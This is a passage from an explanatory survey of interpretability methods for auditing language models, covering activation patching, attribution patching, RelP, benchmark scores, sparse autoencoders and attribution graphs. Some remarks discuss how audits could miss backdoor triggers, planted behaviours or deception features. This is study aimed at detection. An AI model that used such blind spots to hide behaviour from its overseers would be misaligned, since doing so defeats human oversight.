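|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| Names, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Across the eleven combinations of task and model, the routes beat random circuits in eight and did worse in three. They never performed nearly as well as the gradient-based method. These are poor results for a method meant to show users what they can ignore. The name task on GPT-2 Small, where Ferrando and Voita had reported success, was one of the better cases.

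The comparison is somewhat unfair to the routes. Mueller and colleagues had to adapt the formula to a graph that joins components directly, and they looked for one circuit per task rather than one per prediction. Their test also rewards methods for finding what differs between two prompts. The routes include generic heads, which would take up space in a circuit without improving its score much because they do similar work on both prompts. In a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the routes did far better, separating the circuit's connections from the rest as well as the gradient-based method did (both scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and random scores get 0.44).

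The routes also do well at ranking input tokens. Chen and colleagues set the token vectors in 300 sentences to zero one by one, starting with either the most or the least important, and tracked the probability of GPT-2 Small's original prediction. With a good ranking, the probability falls much faster when the most important tokens go first. The average gap between the two probability curves was 0.084 for the routes, compared with 0.085 for Chen and colleagues' own method, UNPACK, and −0.001 for a random ranking. However, the routes failed a finer test. On prompts with three different names, they gave the final name 7.2% of the credit when the predicted token was that name, and also 7.2% when it was one of the other names. AttnLRP, a method that tracks the target token, gave 54.5% and −4.3%.

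The token test is reassuring about which words mattered, but Mueller and colleagues' results deserve more weight when an auditor is choosing which heads to read. According to *RIFT* (2026), researchers have rarely checked whether related methods, which read scores from attention in a single run, agree with causal effects in models of this type. One older method, attention flow, ranked the tokens in exact order of position, from first to last, on 383 of 384 prompts in the Qwen3 models, whatever the prompts were about.

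### Reasoning models and attention choices

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a trace from the answer can end at a token the model has just written instead of in the prompt. GPT-2 Small did not have this problem. If the answer depends on a "17" in the reasoning, the trace ends at that token's vector, and the user has to start another trace to learn why the model wrote "17". *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* describes the reasoning tokens as absorbing importance that should reach the prompt. Its method, FlashTrace, scores a whole stretch of text at once and then repeats the process on the reasoning.

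In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in models that read images. When one model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, none of the ten tokens the routes ranked highest came from the picture. Many were option letters, punctuation or words from the question. Their method, VTRACE, adds up all the direct and indirect paths through the reasoning and rescales the image scores. On one set of visual questions, they restored the input tokens in each method's order of importance and measured how quickly the model's original response became likely again. VTRACE scored 0.581, the routes 0.507, and the other methods between 0.371 and 0.554.

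The routes also treat attention weights as constants, so they show what a head brought over from a token but not why it attended to that token. In the name task, some heads matter mainly because they steer later heads away from the repeated name. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why heads attend to particular tokens with a method called ACC++, which also needs only one run of the model. For a head that attends to a given token, ACC++ splits the outputs of earlier components into pieces along the directions the head uses for matching. It then removes the most influential pieces one at a time, recalculating the attention weight after each, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed pieces explain why the head attended to the token, and ACC++ repeats the process on the heads that produced them.

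This gives each step a small causal test that the routes lack, although it tests the attention weight rather than the model's answer. Franco and colleagues tested the answer separately on the name task and found that deleting the selected pieces often had a measurable effect on it. The graphs are also fairly small. In Gemma 2 2B, the average graph for the name task had 87 components and 215 connections, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. GPT-2 Small used noticeably different circuits depending on the order of the names in the prompt, a difference that a single circuit for the whole task would hide.

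## How else can components be ranked, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

Unlike information flow routes, activation patching tests whether the model's answer depends on a component. It is slow, so researchers have developed several faster ways to estimate its results.

### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right answer becomes "John", so the changed sentence can serve as a contrasting prompt. To measure how much one attention head matters for the choice of name, a researcher takes four steps:

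1. Run the model on the original prompt and record a measure of the behaviour, m, such as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
2. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the activations.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's activation with the saved one and let all later components respond to the change.
4. Subtract the first value of m from the new one.

In general,

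effect(c) = m(original, with c's activation from the contrasting prompt) − m(original)

Suppose m is 3 on the original prompt, −3 on the contrasting prompt and 1 after the replacement. The head's effect is 1 − 3 = −2, a third of the gap between the two prompts. Because the sentences differ by only one word, whatever the head does with the grammar or the store is much the same in both and contributes little to the measured effect. Researchers usually average the effect over many such pairs.

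The replacement could also be zero, or the component's average activation over many prompts. Conmy and colleagues preferred activations from the contrasting prompt because zeros and averages can put the model into a state that no text would produce. Researchers can also patch in reverse, by inserting the original activation into the run on the contrasting prompt and measuring how much of the preference for "Mary" returns.

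Patching needs a separate run for each component. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads take 144 runs per pair of prompts, which is easy, but the neurons of Llama 3.3 70B take 2.3 million, and more if the researcher patches each token position separately. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion neuron activations for Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At ten runs a second, patching them all would take more than eight years for one pair of prompts.

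### The ACDC search

ACDC, from 2023, uses patching to find a whole circuit. It starts with the model's full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming connections one at a time and replaces what each one carries with its value on the contrasting prompt. It then compares the resulting output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, D, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. ACDC deletes the connection permanently if

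D(without the connection) − D(with the connection) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Since the deletions accumulate, ACDC tests each connection in a model that has already lost others, and Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing changed the result.

The search takes one run per connection, so it can take up to 32,491 runs in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in Haklay and colleagues' graph of Llama 3 8B.

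ACDC also tends to miss components that lower the score of the right answer. The known circuit for the name task includes heads that do this. When Conmy and colleagues used the difference between the two names' scores as their measure, ACDC did not recover these heads, because deleting them increases that difference. With the KL divergence, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also kept many other connections.

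### Estimating the effect from gradients

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates the effects of all the replacements together:

estimate(c) = (a′ − a) · g

Here a and a′ are the component's activations on the original and contrasting prompts, and the gradient, g, is the rate at which m changes with each entry of a. If the activation goes from (2, 1) to (0, 2) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.3), the estimated change in m is −2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) = −1.9. One backward pass produces the gradients for every component, so ranking them all takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many there are. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that attribution patching recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC did.

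The formula assumes that m keeps changing at its initial rate from a to a′. This assumption fails badly when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1, which is called saturation. If only one token's match with the head varies, its attention weight is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s is that token's matching score relative to the others. Suppose s is 8 on the original prompt and −1 on the contrasting one. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.27, a change of −0.73. But the slope at s = 8 is only 0.000335, so the estimated change is −9 × 0.000335 = −0.003. The component that caused the drop could therefore be ranked near the bottom.

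Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra runs. They also found that estimates can vanish when a component has two opposing effects. If a component raises m by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later components, its true effect is 0.5, but slightly overestimating the reduction can bring the estimate to zero. To address this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. For Llama 3.3 70B, that would take 80 backward passes.

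They recommend using the estimates only as a first filter. Actually patching the top-ranked components removes the false alarms, and patching random groups of the remaining components gives a statistical limit on how large any missed effects could be. An auditor should do both, because missing a component is a more serious error than a false alarm when looking for hidden behaviour.

It also helps to know which estimates to distrust. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the main part of the error is

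½ · δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a and H holds the second derivatives of m, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Dividing the size of this term by the size of the estimate gives a reliability score. Near 0, the estimate is sound. Near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

Most of the error came from nonlinear steps in the rest of the network. Earlier fixes addressed the curvature of the patched component itself, but when Zhang and Wang corrected for that alone, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. Adding the full term and splitting the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest correcting only the components the score flags. The score already includes the one-step correction, so flagging mainly saves work when the correction takes several steps.

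### Integrated gradients and RelP

Integrated gradients replace the single gradient with an average over Z points on the way from one activation to the other:

estimate(c) = (a′ − a) · (average of g over the Z points)

In the saturated example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of five equal steps gives an estimated change of −0.75, close to the true −0.73. This method has two common versions. One moves the input vectors gradually from the first prompt to the second and collects gradients for all components at each step. The other moves the activations themselves, one layer at a time, so the amount of computation is also multiplied by the number of layers. Both require a lot of computation on large models, which Zhang and Wang put at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters. The intermediate points are also blends of two prompts, so the model is partly responding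 to inputs that no text would produce.

RelP avoids the extra passes by changing the rules of the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the form of attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient, ρ:

estimate(c) = (a′ − a) · ρ

To calculate ρ, RelP treats the nonlinear parts of the model as constants, fixed at their values on the original prompt. It freezes the attention weights and the rescaling factors between layers. If a neuron's nonlinear function turned an input of 2 into 1.95, for example, RelP treats the function as multiplication by 0.977. Where the model multiplies two signals together, as in the gated neurons of Llama, RelP gives each signal half the credit. The calculation still takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

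Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real activation patching on 100 pairs of name sentences in eight models. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the true effects, so its ranking was useless there, while RelP had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's gains were smaller for attention outputs. Like the information flow routes, RelP does not count a component's effect on later heads' attention patterns. It also needs its own choice of rules for each new model design, whereas attribution patching works on any model with gradients.

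### Faithfulness and completeness

A ranking becomes a circuit when the researcher keeps the top of the list and switches off the rest. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything switched off. In the example, m(M) is 3. If switching off means inserting activations from the contrasting prompt, m(∅) is −3. A circuit with m(C) = 2.4 therefore has a faithfulness of 5.4 ÷ 6 = 0.9.

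Completeness applies the same formula to everything outside the circuit:

completeness(C) = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

The best completeness score is 0, meaning none of the behaviour remains without the circuit. A model with two separate mechanisms for the same task could have a circuit with perfect faithfulness and poor completeness.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore use two summary scores in MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share k of the model's connections, then

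CPR = the area under f(k) from k = 0 to k = 1

CMD = the area between f(k) and the line f = 1

CPR rewards finding components that help the model perform the task, while a low CMD means that the circuit matches the full model even where the model performs badly. CMD is more useful for auditing, because an auditor wants to explain behaviour that may be undesirable. The information flow routes did poorly on CMD.

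### What the benchmark found

MIB uses four tasks: completing the name sentences, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The test names do not appear in the public data, so a method cannot succeed by fitting particular names. The table gives CMD scores for methods that rank connections. Exact patching was too slow for the larger models.

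| Method | Names, GPT-2 Small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

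Integrated gradients on the inputs did best overall, but plain attribution patching matched or beat both versions of integrated gradients on the science questions, the most realistic task.

Exact activation patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that the other methods were designed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues could run it on only a few examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that patching measures the effect of removing one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing thousands at once. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) demonstrates a simple case in which the effect of changing one pathway depends on another pathway into the same component.

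Methods that score whole components did much worse than methods that score connections. Attribution patching on whole components had CMD scores between 0.28 and 0.69, partly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, so the circuits cannot be as small. Auditors examine heads and neurons rather than connections, so they cannot directly use the benchmark's best-scoring rankings to choose what to examine.

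Later entries improved some scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. One team averaged the scores of four methods and raised the CPR for names in GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign when the team resampled the prompts. This reduced CMD to 0.01 for names in Qwen, but on the colour questions in Llama 3.1 8B the method scored 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching. RelP has been more consistent so far. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), it had the best CMD on three Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on the other two.

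Models with known circuits allow a more direct test. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on 17 tasks, using small transformers built to contain a specified circuit. The circuits from integrated gradients differed from the true ones by 2.98 connections on average, and those from attribution patching by 3.61. Circuits from a new method, CircuitLasso, differed by 3.16, and the method took a third of the time that integrated gradients did. For all three, between 72% and 81% of the errors were missing connections, so a component's absence from a circuit is weaker evidence than its presence.

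### Choosing the contrast

The contrasting prompt largely defines the task, so changing it can change the circuit. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, replacing a name in the sentence with a random one changes the task from producing the right name to preferring it over a random one. The type of replacement also matters. On tiny transformers compiled from short programs, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from contrasting prompts, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), even measuring probabilities instead of scores can change which components rank highest.

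One reply is that these results are answers to different questions, and that a researcher specifies the question by stating the contrast. Lan and colleagues recommend trying several sets of prompts and reporting how much the results vary. This is good advice for explaining a known behaviour, but an auditor who does not yet suspect anything has no contrast to vary.

Some behaviours also have no correct answer to measure against. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate, and checks that its measure tracks the behaviour before ranking components. An auditor investigating flattery or political bias would need to make the same check.

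### Backups and dormant pathways

Removing a component may not change the model's output, because other components compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites McGrath and colleagues' 2023 work on this "hydra effect". Suppose either of two heads can supply the name "Mary". Patching either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, so both have an effect of zero and rank at the bottom. Only patching both together shows that the model needs at least one of them.

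Reverse patching catches this case, because putting either head's original activation into the contrasting run restores "Mary". It fails when the model needs both heads, because restoring one is not enough, but ordinary patching works there. Running both directions is safer than running one. Testing groups of components would be more thorough, but Llama 3.3 70B has 13.1 million pairs of attention heads alone.

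If a backup would keep a behaviour going after a head is deleted, zero is the correct score for an auditor who wants to know whether deleting that head would stop the behaviour. The score is misleading only as a guide to which heads normally produce the behaviour.

Patching can also create effects that the model never shows without intervention. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 for patches that replace only one direction within an activation. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second, but it is always 0. Replacing the whole "Mary" activation with the "John" one turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0) and has no effect. Replacing only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1) gives (0, −1), which changes the second entry and may change the output. The researcher would conclude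 that the diagonal direction carries the name, although the model never uses that pathway.

Wu and colleagues, whose method searches for such directions, replied that the explanation remains useful if it lets people predict and control the model (recounted in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). That is a fair defence for someone who wants to steer a model, but it is less helpful to an auditor who needs to know what the model does when nobody interferes. Replacing whole heads or neurons avoids the particular problem in the example, which is a reason to prefer it when an audit has to identify the parts a model actually uses.

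### When several circuits fit

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent ways to assign logical roles to its neurons.

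Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons wide to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. A bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

These networks are far smaller than a language model, and they learned only one simple task. Training them on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, so a model that performs thousands of tasks might have fewer possible explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, since several circuits can be equally small.

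Two circuits that agree on every tested prompt may disagree on the next one, and auditors worry about untested prompts. This is a problem for a pragmatist who again replies that any circuit will do if it predicts the model's behaviour. There is some evidence of the problem in real language models. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) notes that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model.

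Some methods produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis reported activity related to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper's own example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights, so the model had learned nothing. Some of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still correlated with whether the review was positive.

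The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and report only what stands out from it. This need not take much computation. Twenty random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% level of significance, and some forms of randomisation need no more than one extra run. In a similar check in 2023, Conmy and colleagues found that two alternatives to ACDC could fit circuits to networks with reset weights when activations were replaced with zeros, which suggests that these methods were more likely to find circuits that did not exist. The test catches false discoveries, but it cannot show which of two circuits is better when both beat the random copies.

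### A proposal for reviewing the claims

Lan and colleagues begin their 2026 proposal with two studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs the same task. In 2025, a third study showed that both were partly right, and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. Peer reviewers had approved each paper separately, and nobody was responsible for checking them against each other.

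One proposal is a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of a paper at any time after it appears. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as a test that every claimed circuit should pass, and revise them as evidence changes. Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert anyone following them. AI agents could trace these links and rerun the code, and people would check their work.

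Lan and colleagues argue that even if a method only has to work in practice, somebody still has to define "works". For example, a steering method may do well on one benchmark but fail on the inputs it receives in use. Lan and colleagues also want the guidelines to be minimal and open to removal, because others may worry that standards would discourage new ideas.

The platform would mainly help auditors by recording the contrast, replacement and measure used for each published circuit, since changing any of them can change the result. It would not settle which of several equally good circuits is the right one. It also depends on researchers doing checks that do little for their careers. Lan and colleagues suggest public reviewing portfolios as an incentive, but acknowledge that they have no active users yet.

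## Should the auditor examine neurons or learned features?

Patching and RelP can rank either neurons or the learned features of a sparse autoencoder, so an auditor has to decide which to rank. For several years most researchers preferred learned features because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2026 several studies argued that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had thought.

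### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by collecting the passages that activate it most and looking for a common theme, but often they can't find one. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. When it is active, they cannot tell which of the four triggered it.

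The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Even two neurons can represent three concepts:

cats = (1, 0)

cars = (−0.5, 0.87)

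Korean = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with the concept's direction and ignores negative results. If the text is about cars, the results are −0.5 for cats, 1 for cars and −0.5 for Korean, so only cars registers, which is correct. If the text is about both cats and cars, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts register at half their true strength. The packing therefore works well if the concepts rarely occur together. But the first neuron responds to all three concepts, so someone reading its examples would see an arbitrary mixture.

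### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition is the problem, the remedy is to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations, x, turns it into a longer list of feature activations, f, and uses these to rebuild the original vector:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both matrices and the vectors b and c to minimise

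loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each x with only a few of its m features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate rebuilt vector. The columns of W₂ have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features.

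An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, which is not enough for tracing a circuit through a feed-forward block. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out, a learned feature is typically a combination of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Their transcoder imitates the whole block instead. It reads the block's input and learns to predict its output:

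loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Here MLP(x) is the block's real output and T(x) is the transcoder's. Ignoring attention and rescaling, feature i in one layer contributes fᵢ · (wᵢ · vⱼ) to feature j in a later layer, where wᵢ is the vector that feature i writes and vⱼ is the pattern that feature j reads. The term wᵢ · vⱼ depends only on the weights, so an investigator can calculate it before choosing a prompt.

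### The trouble with bigger dictionaries

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 in the same year. Reading the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder at one minute each would take about 280 years of full-time work, and those features cover only one layer.

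Even that dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Most of these are probably useless, but an auditor can't easily tell a useless feature from one that responds to something very rare, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

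A bigger dictionary doesn't add much reading for any one token, since all three autoencoders averaged fewer than 300 active features per token. But it makes the selection problem worse through feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into three when the dictionary grew from 512 features to 4,096. If a broad feature splits into twelve narrow ones, each active on a twelfth of the prompts, each gets about a twelfth of the broad feature's average score. All twelve could then fall below the cut-off, even though the concept matters as much as before.

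Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues coined the term for cases where a feature that seems to represent a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific feature represents the concept there instead. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "short". If both are active at strength 1 on "short", the penalty is 2λ. If the "short" feature also includes the direction for beginning with S, it can represent both alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary whose S feature is inactive on "short". In the same way, a feature labelled "deception" could stay inactive on the kind of deception an auditor is looking for.

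The penalty also causes errors in the copy. If x contains a single concept of strength a, and the dictionary has exactly the right direction for it, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 3 is recorded as 2.8, and one of strength 0.1 is recorded as 0. Designs without the penalty avoid this shrinkage but still discard weak features, and every design misses concepts that the dictionary has no direction for. The remainder, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error, and it can be large. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the copies from its 16-million-feature dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

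Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how the early enthusiasm faded: teams that built dictionaries for the same model got different features, a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to unrelated text, and practical uses such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. The disagreement between teams matters most for selection, because if two dictionaries divide up the same activations differently, the auditor's shortlist depends partly on which one they used.

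### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's most ambitious use of learned features is the attribution graph, a map of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) sets out the method. It relies on a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the transcoder has 30 million features. The researchers build a graph in five steps:

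1. Run the model on the prompt, and fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values they took.
2. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, and add an error term at each layer and token so that the output still matches the original model's exactly.
3. Make a node for every active feature, every token of the prompt, every error term and each of the likeliest next tokens.
4. Calculate how much each node contributes directly to each later one. With the nonlinear steps fixed, the contributions into a feature add up to its total input, apart from constant terms.
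5. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

To prune the graph, they convert the contributions into shares and multiply the shares along each path to the output. If a feature supplies 30% of a node's input, and that node supplies half of the output's input, the path adds 15% to the feature's total. (Information flow routes lack this step.) The nodes with the highest totals are kept. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.

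People then read examples of the text that activates each remaining feature, label it, merge similar features into groups, and test the resulting explanation by changing those groups in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was working out the state first.

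According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding the circuits in a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. If each graph takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, an auditor would spend about twelve hours to get one useful graph.

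Like information flow routes, the graphs also don't show why a head attended to a particular token. Their error terms have no interpretation, so a planted behaviour that the transcoder failed to learn would appear only as "error". Other groups nevertheless found the method useful enough to adopt. On Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reported replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

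### Circuits made of neurons

All this work on dictionaries assumed that neurons would do worse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier comparisons had not used the actual neurons. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The feed-forward block multiplies the neurons' activations by a matrix, the down-projection, to get the 4,096 numbers it adds to the residual stream. Earlier work had treated those 4,096 outputs as neurons, although each is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neuron activations.

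The difference may matter because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with individual neurons during training. No such function acts on the outputs. One could rotate the output space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and (apart from details of the rescaling) get the same model with entirely different output numbers.

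The experiments in "Sparse Feature Circuits" include tests of subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". A harder version puts a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must still be singular to agree with "athlete". For each of four such tasks, the researchers ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring ones as the circuit and set everything else to its average activation. They then checked the circuit on 40 new pairs.

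With integrated gradients, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of block outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, the modified backward pass, neuron circuits were about as small as feature circuits. A circuit of about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000, was then nearly perfectly faithful and complete.

This is good evidence that neurons can form compact circuits, though agreement is a simple grammatical task. The autoencoders in the comparison were also small by current standards, with eight features for each entry of the vector they rebuild, or about 33,000 per layer. Features from a better autoencoder might again give more compact circuits than neurons do.

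For an auditor, the more useful result is that the method worked without contrasting prompts. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its RelP coefficient by its whole activation, instead of by the change in activation between two prompts. The circuits were again considerably smaller than those made of block outputs. The researchers still used sentence pairs to check the results, but an auditor with only a suspicious output could at least rank the neurons.

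They then repeated the Dallas question on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Because they used the sum of the five highest next-token scores as the measure, they did not need to specify the right answer. RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of that sum. They hand-picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Changing the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing those in the sixth, for the general idea of a state, did not. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

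An auditor would struggle to narrow the 257 neurons down to 23. Arora and colleagues knew from the earlier study which groups to look for, and they had also excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. Someone without a hypothesis to confirm would have to make sense of the other 234 neurons too. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for better ways of clustering and describing them.

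### The dispute over readable neurons

A compact circuit is of little use if people can't interpret its parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that they mostly can. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the opposite view in 2020 with a neuron from an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The essay reinterprets this neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. These extra cases matter because, with enough imagination, people can find a common theme in almost any two pictures.

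For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. The model has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons each, so if the sample is representative, between 66,000 and 131,000 poles remain unexplained.

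Cammarata thinks most neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts result from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Other neurons appear mixed because the tools used to study them are poor. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because it also fires when the next word will be "boat", and the tool examined only the preceding words.

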